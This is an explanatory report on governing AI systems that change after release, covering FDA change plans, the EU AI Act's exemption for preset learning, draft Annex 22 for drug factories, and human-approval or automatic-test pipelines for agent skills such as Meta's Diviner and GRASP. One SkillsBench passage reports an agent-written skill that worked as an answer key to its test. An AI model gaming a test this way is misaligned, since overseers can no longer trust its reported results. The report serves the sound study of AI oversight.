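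Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) calls what appears to be a GE HealthCare product "self-updating", but the article's summary describes developers no longer having to restart the regulatory process for each change. That is true of any device with a preauthorized change plan, including one whose updates all come from the company's engineers. The iLet insulin pump does adapt to each user, but a pump can adjust doses without changing the algorithm that calculates them.

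The law doesn't rule out a device that retrains itself. The FDA's guidance explicitly covers automatic updates, under the name "continuous learning". But a company would have to submit a plan specifying in advance what the software may change and how it will test itself. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that such a plan is not general permission for autonomous learning or for replacing a model at will.

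### Why so few devices have a plan

Most companies haven't used plans even for updates they make themselves. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined the AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan. The earliest of these plans dates from the third quarter of 2023, more than a year before the final guidance.

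The researchers also looked for four elements that the FDA recommends, namely the three parts of the plan and a way of notifying users. Here is how many of the plans reported each one:

| Element | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Notification of users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The study covers public reporting, and the FDA lets companies keep trade secrets out of public documents, so the other 28% of plans may well contain the missing elements. Even so, a hospital that can't find out how a company will test its updates has to trust both the company and the FDA. Among the plans that described how users would hear about changes, 70% relied on labels or instructions, and only 30% included writing to users directly.

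Dabek and colleagues consider the low numbers a possible missed opportunity but attribute them only to "unidentified barriers". They found that companies with varying levels of experience had obtained plans, which suggests that inexperience isn't the main obstacle.

Several factors may help explain the low uptake. Plans are optional, and the final guidance came out only near the end of the study's second year. Some companies may not intend to make significant changes, and smaller changes don't need a new application. A plan also costs money up front, because the company has to design tests for updates it may never make and negotiate them with the FDA before it can sell the product. If it expects only one big update, a second application may be simpler. A plan should be most attractive to a company that expects to retrain often, so low uptake could partly mean that few companies expect to.

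### Objections to approving changes in advance

Tarry Singh argues in a blog post that plans don't solve the problem of adaptive AI, because they cover only what engineers thought of perhaps eighteen months earlier, before knowing what users would want. The FDA's example of an intensive-care monitor supports this point. In one version, the manufacturer retrains the monitor and finds it can now predict instability before it begins. Such a warning could save lives, but nobody had planned for it, so the company must apply again before it can claim this ability.

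The FDA has good reason to require this, because the plan's tests measured how well the monitor detects a crisis that has already started, but not how often it would predict one that never came. A false prediction might lead staff to treat a stable patient. A plan can speed up expected improvements, but unexpected ones still need a new review. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that without plans even routine refinements could wait in a regulatory queue.

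A more serious weakness is that the company runs the tests and judges the results itself. When it later applies for another change, it has to summarize the updates it has made, but the FDA doesn't intend to review their adequacy again. The main safeguards are the fixed pass marks, the records the company must keep, and the penalties for departing from the plan. These should deter a company from releasing an update that has clearly failed, but they offer less protection if a test misses something important.

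According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, the FDA has noted that static tests aren't designed to predict how a device behaves in everyday use. Monitoring after release is the obvious answer, and companies should describe it in their plans. But the amount of monitoring depends on the plan. In its guidance, the FDA asks whether the company has criteria for rolling back an update "if applicable", so a plan could have no such criteria.

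Generative AI, which can write a whole X-ray report instead of flagging one condition, fits the system less well. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such a device can change through its prompts, safety filters or underlying model. The model often belongs to another company. A plan depends on the manufacturer knowing when it has made a change, so that it can compare the device before and after. But as Lenz points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change that would trigger a new test.

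In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on these problems in a discussion paper. One idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including periodic tests and checks by clinicians on samples of its work. Lenz thinks change plans could help but doubts the FDA will readily make this trade, because it has been reluctant to do so for other devices. She also objects that the paper doesn't explain how a company should set the requirements that would determine its pass marks. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a basis for discussion and not a policy proposal. The comment period closed on October 19, and according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency intends to follow it with formal guidance.

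## European rules on systems that learn in use

Like the FDA's change plans for medical devices, the EU's AI Act makes an exception for learning systems, but the Act's exception covers many fields, including hiring, education and policing. For drug factories, European regulators have proposed a stricter rule that would bar models that learn in use from critical work.

### What the AI Act exempts

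The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and AI for robot-assisted surgery as examples. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

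After that, a change needs a new assessment only if it is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

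Under Article 43(4), if a system keeps learning after release, the resulting changes are not substantial modifications as long as the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes beforehand. This matters because a provider could describe a change without testing it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

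For hiring systems, Article 43 has the provider carry out the conformity assessment without an outside examiner. A provider that wants its system to keep learning therefore sets the limits, tests them and accepts the results itself. National authorities can intervene later, but no outside body has to authorize the limits beforehand, whereas the FDA does so for medical devices.

### A hiring system that retunes its scores

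CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) uses the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised on the series that includes this paper.

Suppose the software gives job applicants up to 40 points for experience, 40 for a skills test and 20 for availability. Every month it compares its scores with managers' ratings of recent recruits and adjusts these maximums. In the original assessment, the provider declared that each maximum could move by up to 5 points from its starting value. The provider also set a minimum accuracy and a maximum difference between the shortlisting rates of men and women, and tested the software at the ends of the ranges.

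In March the software raises availability to 23 points, lowers experience to 37 and passes the tests. The provider planned for and documented this change, so it is exempt and can take effect without anyone's approval.

In June the software finds that recruits who live near the shop stay longer, and it proposes distance from home as a fourth factor. The provider never considered this factor. Distance can act as a proxy for income or ethnic background, so adding it could affect the system's compliance with the requirements on bias. The change would probably be a substantial modification, and the provider would need a new conformity assessment before using it. EU product guidance would let the provider avoid repeating tests of anything the change doesn't affect.

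The provider could have made the June change exempt too, by including distance in the original assessment and testing it there. The exemption therefore depends on both how risky the change is and how well the provider predicted what the software would learn.

Real changes are often harder to classify. CERRE considers several to the same software:

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
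| The retailer also uses it to choose staff for promotion, adds attendance data and has it analyze applicants' videos | Probably, unless the original assessment covered this |
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Unclear: the software still ranks applicants, but for jobs that the provider didn't assess |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Unclear: this is routine, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
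| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the settings menu | Unclear: the code and training data stay the same, but the risks may not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | It depends on whether the original assessment anticipated the replacement |

If the retailer makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider of the modified system and takes over the provider's duties, including the new assessment. A personnel manager could make such a modification by accident when changing options in a settings menu.

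### Learning from the people it chose

Article 15 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The Act calls this influence a feedback loop.

The hiring software is prone to a feedback loop because it receives ratings only for people who got jobs. Suppose that 500 applicants have never worked in a shop, and the software scores them slightly too low, so the retailer hires only ten of them. By bad luck, four of the ten leave within weeks. The software then gives more weight to experience, and the next month the retailer hires only five applicants without it. Because the software gets no ratings for the people it screens out, it has less and less evidence that could correct the mistake. NELL had a similar problem when it trained on its own false beliefs.

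Each of these adjustments could stay within the 5-point range, so the range alone would not satisfy Article 15. As one remedy, the retailer could hire a few applicants at random from those who meet the basic requirements, whatever their score, and let the software learn from their ratings too. The retailer would then miss out on some recruits it would have preferred. The Act lets the provider choose the remedy.

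### How much a provider can declare in advance

The largest gap in the exemption is the meaning of "pre-determined". A range of 5 points is clearly a predetermined change. A declaration that the software may use "any weights that improve accuracy" also describes the learning in advance, but hardly limits it. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment. A broad definition should require more testing, since the provider must show that everything it allows would comply. But Article 43(4) doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and a provider that assesses itself has an incentive to settle for less.

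Small updates can also add up to a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that regulators consider checking for this periodically, though it warns of the extra work for companies. Comparing each new version with the original, as the FDA wants for medical devices, would avoid much of this work.

Another difficulty arises when one system uses another's results. In CERRE's hospital example, one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery. After surgery, a second program uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm, with tighter thresholds for high-risk patients. The first program's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. If some of those patients move to a lower risk class, the second program will be slower to sound an alarm about them, even though nobody has changed it. The update is probably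 exempt when judged alone, but the two programs together may have become less safe.

It is also unclear when testing becomes use. Companies often test a new version by giving it to some users and comparing the results. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a trial on real job applicants could count as putting a modified system into use. The Act allows such trials of high-risk systems under rules that require a test plan and the consent of the people involved.

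The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to a list reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. They were still in preparation when CERRE published its study in June 2026. Separate draft guidelines, which the Commission released on May 19, help companies decide whether a system is high-risk, Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. CERRE would like the guidelines on substantial modification to include examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial, with numerical thresholds where feasible. It also recommends that routine updates generally stay exempt. That exemption would benefit CERRE's corporate members, but the recommendation is reasonable if someone checks the cumulative effect of the updates.

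Providers have time to wait for an answer because a July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due in August 2026 and August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), systems already in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This may leave a loophole for learning systems. If hiring software was designed to retune itself and went into service in November 2027, its provider could argue that later retuning is part of the original design. The software might then keep learning for years without having to meet Article 15.

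### Only static models in critical drug manufacturing

The draft *Annex 22* is much stricter. The Commission and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, published it for consultation in July 2025. It would become part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards that drug factories must meet. It covers AI in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

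The draft covers only static models that always give the same output for the same input. Models that learn during use "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and neither should large language models, whose answers can vary. The glossary nevertheless copies the AI Act's definition of an AI system, including the phrase about adaptiveness after deployment.

A factory can still improve a static model by retraining it. Suppose a camera system rejects cracked vials, and a new supplier's glass has a slight tint that makes the model reject too many good ones. The engineers retrain the model on pictures of the new vials. Under the draft, the new version would enter use as follows:

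1. The company records the change and decides whether the model needs retesting. This applies to the new glass itself, even before anyone retrains the model. If the company decides against a retest, it has to justify that fully.
2. An expert on the process approves the pass marks before the test. They must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, such as inspection by eye.
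3. The company tests the new version on vials that played no part in its training, with enough examples of each kind of defect. People who have had access to the test data may not train the model unless they work alongside a colleague who hasn't.
4. Reviewers check which features of the pictures led to each decision, in case the model is responding to the tint instead of the cracks.
5. The new version goes into use. The company guards against unauthorized changes, monitors the model's performance and checks that incoming vials still resemble those it tested.

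The model may learn from the factory's experience, but people must test and accept each update before it takes effect. The draft rules out automatic updates in critical work, even within preset limits.

Running a test this thorough after every automatic update would be hard. Suppose human inspectors miss 1% of cracked vials. To show with 95% confidence that a model does no worse, the company would have to test it on about 300 cracked vials without a miss. A model that updated itself every night would need this test 365 times a year. Even if every version were slightly worse than the inspectors, about 18 would be expected to pass by chance. Reusing the same 300 vials would make the results even less reliable, as it could with Fibresolve's test patients. The draft requires the company to record how many times it has used each set of test data.

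### Objections and the 2026 workshop

ISPE (2025), an international society for pharmaceutical engineers, asked regulators to allow models that learn in use in critical work if companies could justify them through a risk assessment. It argued that a ban would restrict innovation and proposed that the annex describe the controls such models would need. It also wanted the text to allow for future models that validate themselves and to consider where people should intervene.

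ISPE's other main objection was to the draft's division of uses into critical and non-critical. It argued that risk is a matter of degree and that existing international guidance already sorts manufacturing models into three levels of impact. The draft also doesn't define "direct impact", so a cautious company might treat nearly every use as critical. This criticism is fair, though a better boundary would still leave some high-risk uses.

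The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many respondents opposed banning specific technologies, such as large language models, and preferred rules based on how each technology is used.

In response, the agency held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026, with an open session for experts on the first day and a closed one for the drafting group on the second. According to the event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked the experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive models, how companies should validate them, and how guardrails (automatic safeguards around a model) could remain effective as the model changes. It also asked whether any critical decisions were beyond what guardrails and human oversight could make acceptable, in any combination. EMA's *Draft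 agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations as leaders of all six topics, including regulatory pathways for adaptive models. Academics and regulators were also invited, but the industry's case was bound to be prominent.

The agency had expected to publish the final Annex 22 by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting on data and AI, give early 2027. The text was still a consultation draft on November 4, when the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari discussed it in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

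The final version could relax the ban on language models and keep the ban on learning in use. A language model with frozen weights doesn't learn in use, even if its answers vary, so a company can test one version many times and estimate how often it fails.

### Whether the differences justify two answers

Without the AI Act's exemption, a provider might need a new conformity assessment whenever a system learned something that affected its compliance, even if the provider had already tested for that change. The draft annex gives no reason for excluding learning models. The reason may be that in some uses, which the agency mentioned in its questions to the experts, a fault would be hard to detect but could seriously harm patients.

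Severity alone can't explain why the two rules differ, because the AI Act's exemption covers AI in surgical robots as well as in hiring. A bad hiring decision usually can't kill people, but a bad update to a surgical robot's AI could be as deadly as a bad batch of an injected drug.

If anything, ease of testing favors the opposite arrangement, because a system that keeps learning is easier to test in a factory than in a personnel department. A laboratory can determine whether a vial is cracked, but nobody can find out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

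The better argument for the draft's position is that a factory has less to gain from automatic adaptation. Manufacturers try to keep conditions constant, so a change in the data is often a sign that something has gone wrong. Deteriorating lighting is one of the draft's own examples. As a lamp dims, a static model performs worse, so someone notices and replaces the lamp. A learning model might adapt to the poor light, and no one might notice the problem until the pictures were too dark to show a fine crack. Waiting for approval also does relatively little harm if the factory can return to human inspection while it tests a new version.

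Hiring software can wait for human approval too, since no applicant suffers if its scoring is updated a month later. Automatic learning is much more valuable in an insulin pump, because the user may need a different dose today. The Act offers both the same exemption, regardless of how much they benefit from learning automatically.

A static model can still go wrong in a new setting, even when people approve each result. Bhandari advised a drug company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems and sent each rating to the quality team for approval. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products. When the company used it at a packaging site, the words it associated with serious problems, such as "sterile", did not appear, so it rated everything medium or low. Staff approved the ratings because each looked plausible by itself. Only a periodic review,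 which compared several months of ratings by site, revealed the error. The company now requires a formal assessment before it uses the tool at a new site.

These differences justify a stricter starting point for drug factories, but probably not a complete ban. Suppose the vial inspection system could adjust only its brightness correction, between two fixed values. The company could test the whole range in advance, as the bank could with its fraud threshold, and set an alarm to go off when the correction reached either limit, which would alert it to a failing lamp. The draft would exclude this system along with one that rewrote all its weights every night. The AI Act is too permissive, because it could exempt either system if the provider had declared the changes in advance, and it doesn't specify how thoroughly the provider must have tested them.

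## AI agents whose new rules need human approval

An AI agent whose language model does not change can still learn while in use by adding to the written files it works from. Because people can read these files, some developers require a person to approve each change before it takes effect.

### Learning through written files

A language model starts each session with no memory of the last one. If a coding agent finds out on Monday which command runs a company's tests, it has to find out again on Tuesday unless the command is in a file. Developers therefore keep instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, that the agent loads at the start of every session.

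Skills are more specialized. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent first sees only a skill's name and a short description, and reads the full text only if the skill fits the task. An agent can therefore have hundreds of skills without reading them all each time.

Retraining could teach the same lessons, but the result would belong to one model, whereas a skill can move to a new one.

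### From a failed diagnosis to a new skill

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent system of the same name, which Meta uses to find the causes of failures in its computing infrastructure. When an alert goes off, a lead agent plans an investigation and sends other agents to query logs, measurements and records of recent changes. The agents use skills, which each explain how to make one check, and workflows, which link skills into a plan for one class of incident. Every skill and workflow has an owner, and most of the expertise comes from the teams that run the services.

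Suppose that servers start rejecting requests, and Diviner blames a software update from the same hour. Engineers later find that another service had begun sending requests in a format the servers couldn't read. Diviner had no skill for checking the format. A new one would go through five stages:

1. **Reviewed failure.** Once the engineers have established the cause, an AI judge compares it with the saved record of Diviner's investigation. The judge scores whether Diviner found the exact cause, whether it at least pointed in a useful direction, and whether evidence supported its claims. It also tags what went wrong, here a missing check. Experts audit its scores.
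2. **Proposed change.** Software groups failures that recur and picks the smallest thing that could fix them. A missing check calls for a skill, checks in the wrong order call for a new workflow, and unavailable evidence calls for a better tool. The proposal names its owner, the cases behind it and the expected effect.
3. **Replay on past cases.** The old and new versions investigate the same past incidents, using the original alert and saved responses from the tools. Neither version gets the engineers' conclusions. The new version must do better on the target cases without getting materially worse on other relevant ones, in accuracy, speed or use of tools.
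4. **Owner's decision.** The owner sees the changed text, the evidence for it, the replay results and any regressions, and then approves, revises or rejects the proposal.
5. **Publication.** The approved skill gets a new version number, and later investigations can use it. Meta keeps monitoring it and can disable it or roll it back.

Diviner needs human approval only for lasting changes. During an investigation, the lead agent can add, drop or reorder workflow steps without approval as evidence comes in, but these changes end with the investigation. The investigating agents can't publish skills themselves, and they only advise on incidents, so a bad skill would mostly waste engineers' time.

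### Why a passed replay doesn't publish a change

A proposal that passes its replay only becomes eligible for the owner's review. Ghosh and colleagues set this limit because a replay compares two versions on preserved evidence but doesn't recreate the incident. It can't reproduce live permissions, limits on how fast an agent may query a service, or the timing of many queries at once. For example, a new check could work on saved responses but overload a real monitoring service.

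A replay also can't supply evidence that nobody saved. This is a particular problem for a skill that adds a check, because the original investigation may never have covered what the new check examines. If no one kept samples of the rejected requests, the replay can't show whether the format check would have found the fault.

A less obvious weakness is that the proposed skill was based on the engineers' conclusions, even though Diviner withholds those conclusions from both versions during the replay. A skill containing the rule "when requests are rejected, suspect the advertising service" could score well on the old incidents but misdirect the next investigation. An owner who knows the service would probably recognize that the rule only gives the answer to one past incident.

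The owner's judgment is limited too, because nobody can tell from a skill's text how it will behave when a hundred agents use it during an outage. Ghosh and colleagues treat later investigations as the real test of whether an update lasts, so an approved skill still needs monitoring.

Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service from Chalef and colleagues, by default accepts new skills that pass automatic checks, because waiting for a reviewer would delay each one. Customers can instead require human approval for all new skills, or only for those that use certain tools, such as one that moves money.

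### A 90% approval rate and a 20–40% gain

Diviner's update process has completed more than 100 cycles and proposed about 30 new skills. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them, so they refused about three at most.

Ghosh and colleagues stress that the 90% acceptance rate covers only proposals that had already passed validation and replay. They don't report how many failed earlier, so the rate can't show how good the raw proposals were. Owners may accept most proposals because the replay removes the bad ones, or because a proposal with good replay results is hard to refuse. The hospital trial in which physicians adopted 98.9% of an insulin program's doses has the same ambiguity.

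Measured quality rose by 20–40% among skills that were updated and evaluated again. Across all of Diviner's investigations, the score for useful direction rose by about 5%. Ghosh and colleagues call these early before-and-after measurements. The number of incidents after each change was small, and the mix of incidents may have changed.

Selection alone could produce much of such a gain, because skills are updated after they have done badly. Suppose a skill works half the time but, by bad luck, fails in seven of ten incidents. Even after a useless update, it would probably succeed in about five of the next ten, so its success rate would rise by two thirds, from three in ten, with no real improvement. Ghosh and colleagues say a stronger claim would need a test of the old and new versions on later incidents not used in the proposal or the replay.

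The evidence that written knowledge helps is stronger than the evidence that the update cycle does. In groups of incidents for which experts had written skills and workflows, engineers who used Diviner fixed problems in about 52% less time than those who didn't. In groups without such material, the reduction was 0–10%. The groups may have differed in other ways, such as how well their services were monitored. In a controlled comparison using the same model, Diviner found the exact cause more often than a general-purpose agent, by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 20). But Diviner also had better planning and stricter rules on evidence, so the improvement can't be attributed to the skills alone.

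### An expert's correction as a candidate rule

Diviner's proposals start from failures that software has grouped together. In Agent Gym, a framework from Google Cloud, one person's objection to one decision is enough to start a proposal. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) built a working version for processing invoices. It leaves the original agent unchanged and corrects its output in a separate layer, so the company can always see what the agent decided before the correction.

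Suppose the agent rejects an invoice for an urgent repair because the work authorization form is missing. An accounts specialist explains in ordinary language that this supplier's urgent repairs don't need one. A language model turns the explanation into a candidate rule with exact conditions, such as that the invoice was rejected for a missing form and the service is an urgent repair.

Ordinary code then checks the rule, and the language model can't skip this step. The code first checks that the rule has the right format and applies to the invoice in question. If it doesn't apply, the model broadens the conditions. The code then runs the conditions on a sample of other invoices to look for side effects. If the rule would also apply to three invoices from a different supplier, for example, the model narrows it, perhaps by adding the supplier's name. If side effects remain after three rounds,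 the specialist gets a warning about them. No rule takes effect until a person approves it.

This check is more exact than a replay of Diviner's skills because each condition either matches an invoice or doesn't. It shows which sampled invoices a rule would affect, but not whether the correction is right, and a language model generates some corrections each time the rule applies. Omran and colleagues therefore overstate the check when they say it guarantees a rule's correctness before approval. The sample can also miss invoices that a rule would wrongly affect. If there is one such invoice in every 200, a random sample of 200 would contain none about 37% of the time. Narrowing a rule to one supplier also means it won't fix the same mistake for another.

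A specialist's approval is usually enough for a rule of this kind. Omran and colleagues suggest that in some cases an administrator or senior manager should approve it too, though they don't say which cases. They require approval from several people for permanent changes to the agent's own logic or to the system's "constitution", which includes a book of business rules. This makes sense because another part of Agent Gym uses that book to judge whether the agent's decisions comply, so a specialist who could rewrite the book alone could change both a decision and the standard for judging it.

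The code also checks for conflicts with existing rules and backs up the whole set before each change. But the system doesn't yet track how well each rule performs or retire rules that are no longer useful. Omran and colleagues report no figures on whether the approved rules made invoice processing more accurate.

### Rules from code review

Programmers review each other's code before using it, so software teams already have people who correct an agent's work. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a team that turned these corrections into rules. When programmers accepted a reviewer's comment, they asked whether the same mistake could plausibly happen elsewhere. If so, the correction became a rule in a shared instruction file, and changes to that file went through the team's normal review.

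In four weeks the file grew from 5 behavioral rules to 18, plus a 15-item checklist for the agent to complete before submitting code. Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake and found that none recurred in 74 "session-exposures" after the team added a rule against it.

That number overstates the amount of evidence, because it comes from only 11 working sessions. Each session counted once for every rule already in force, so one session could add nine exposures. Only four sessions were mainly for writing code. In others the agent reviewed code or investigated failures, and may have had no chance to make some of the nine mistakes. Aggarwal and Ghalaty had no comparison group and describe their results as initial evidence, not proof that the rules caused the improvement.

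Seven of the 18 rules (39%) came from human reviewers, four from automated review tools, four from the agent's own analysis, and three from failures in live systems. People could still approve a rule that came from a machine, because it had to go through the shared file. Aggarwal and Ghalaty consider human validation important because the agent treats the file as authoritative, so a wrong rule would cause the same error in every session.

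### Why human authorship isn't human approval

Some of the best-known evidence on who should write skills comes from SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested 18 combinations of model and agent software. Skills supplied by human contributors raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before attempting the task:

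| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote itself | Skills from contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents with their own skills did worse than agents with none. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives a much smaller loss of 1.3 points, from an earlier version of SkillsBench.

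The low scores don't always mean the skills were bad. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the skills. In one Claude Code task, the agent used up its attempt writing the skill before it had saved an answer. Other skills presented errors as fact. One listed the unit of a 3D model's measurements as millimeters, and the agent's result was off by a factor of a thousand. That example is disputable, though, because the researchers later changed the test to accept millimeters too.

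The clearest success was suspicious because the skill named the exact parts of an app that were at fault and listed every item the test would check, which made it an answer key. The same danger arises when software drafts a skill from the incidents it will use for the replay.

The contributors' skills had advantages besides who wrote them, so these results don't show that people must write an agent's rules. Li and colleagues chose those skills from the top quarter for quality, had maintainers review them, and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Some of the skills came from public collections, and the screening for AI-written text covered the task instructions, not the skills. Nobody reviewed the agents' own skills, which the agents wrote before solving the task. Diviner's proposals, by contrast, come from failures that people have already explained.

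To test approval fairly, SkillsBench would need two more groups, one with model-written skills that people had reviewed and one with human-written skills that nobody had reviewed. *Skill∞* (2026) does show that a machine can write good skills if they are tested. In its trials on SkillsBench, the pass rate was 60.7% with automatically optimized skills, 56.4% with the contributors' skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills that the agent wrote for itself.

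Skills written by humans aren't always useful either. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the contributors' skills than without them. Some skills prescribed a more complicated procedure than the task needed.

### What reviewers notice in a written rule

Reviewers can only catch a bad rule if they look at it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 proposed changes to agents' instruction files in public software projects. In 71.9% of them, no human or AI raised a real point about the instructions. Most of these changes (69%) were part of a larger update, so reviewers often discussed the code and ignored the new instructions. The true share without real review may be higher, because the study included only updates with at least one comment from someone other than the author.

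When people did comment, they raised different concerns from AI reviewers:

| Concern | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The rule has no practical value | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule shouldn't exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| It conflicts with another rule or with the project | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, layout or structure | 2.8% | 19.0% |

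Human reviewers are useful here because they know the project. One pointed out that an instruction referred to a folder the project didn't have. Another noticed that permission to display any file would let the agent read passwords and send them to the model's provider.

Yang and colleagues then gave three AI agents access to the whole project and had them review 446 of the changes. The agents found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns people had raised. They got no credit for valid points that people had missed, and newer models may do better. Still, such an AI reviewer would be a poor substitute for Diviner's owners.

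Human reviewers may approve a rule that sounds right but doesn't fit the system. Most reviewers would approve "Website code must never import database code", for example. But if the existing code already does this in twenty places, the rule conflicts with the code the agent is copying. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 such rules and found that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. Nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. A program can find these violations, so a team could check for them before asking anyone to approve a rule.

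Interactions between rules are harder to see. In Aggarwal and Ghalaty's study, one of the coding team's rules required the agent to always close a certain type of resource after use. A later rule prohibited it from closing network clients that the framework manages, which are resources of that type. Each rule looks reasonable alone. Someone noticed the contradiction during a code review, and the team added an exception to the first rule. With 18 rules, there are 153 pairs and 816 groups of three to compare. Ghimire and Damian note that instruction files keep growing because people rarely delete old instructions.

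Skills can also interfere without contradicting each other. On SkillsBench, tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10. The tasks differed in other ways, so the number of skills may not be the cause. But *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefit of the same skills fell substantially when agents had to choose which to load and pick them out from irrelevant ones. A new skill might therefore do harm just because its description draws the agent away from a better skill, which a reviewer who reads only the new skill can't see.

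A replay can reveal some of these problems if the agent has its other skills available, and Diviner's replays use a saved version of the whole collection. But the owners of two services could each approve a new skill in the same week, after separate replays, and the agent would then first use both skills together in a live investigation. To prevent this, Meta could replay past incidents with all newly approved skills together before publishing any of them.

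## AI agents that accept their own updates by automatic test

In Meta's Diviner, a person must still approve a new skill after it passes its replay. Some other agents start using a skill or lesson as soon as it passes an automatic test, so what they learn depends on how good the test is.

### How GRASP edits its skills

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for agents that do repetitive work with checkable results, such as looking up lab values and ordering drugs in hospital records. The system starts with no skills and can keep at most ten. Each skill is a short text file that states when the skill applies and what the agent must do, with an example of a failed attempt and its correction.

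The agent works through training tasks in batches of 48. After each batch, a language model labels every failure by its cause, such as "left out the date filter" rather than "wrong answer", because a specific cause suggests a remedy. A skill writer, which uses the same language model as the agent, then proposes up to four edits, starting with the most common causes. Each edit adds, changes or removes one skill. When the skill library is full, the skill writer must remove a skill to add one.

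GRASP decides between the proposals as follows:

1. Pick up to 36 tasks from earlier batches, half of which the agent failed and half of which it passed.
2. Run the agent on these tasks with the current library. Let F₀ be the number of previously failed tasks that it now passes, and R₀ the number of previously passed tasks that it now fails.
3. For each proposed edit, run the agent on the same tasks with an edited copy of the library, and count F and R in the same way.
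4. Give each edit the score (F − F₀) − (R − R₀).
5. Discard every edit whose score is zero or less, and every edit for which R is greater than R₀.
6. Apply the highest-scoring edit that is left. If none is left, keep the library as it is.

The score measures net improvement, while the limit on R separately caps regressions, however many tasks the update fixes. Step 2 is needed because the agent first attempted the tasks with older versions of the library, so some results will already have changed.

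Suppose the agent keeps reporting old potassium readings when a doctor asks for one from the last 24 hours. With the current library, it passes 3 of the 18 previously failed tasks and fails 2 of the 18 previously passed ones. The skill writer proposes two new skills:

| Proposed skill | F | R | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If the question gives a time period, search only that period" | 9 | 1 | (9 − 3) − (1 − 2) = 7 | Accepted |
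| "Search only the last 24 hours" | 13 | 4 | (13 − 3) − (4 − 2) = 8 | Rejected, because 4 is more than 2 |

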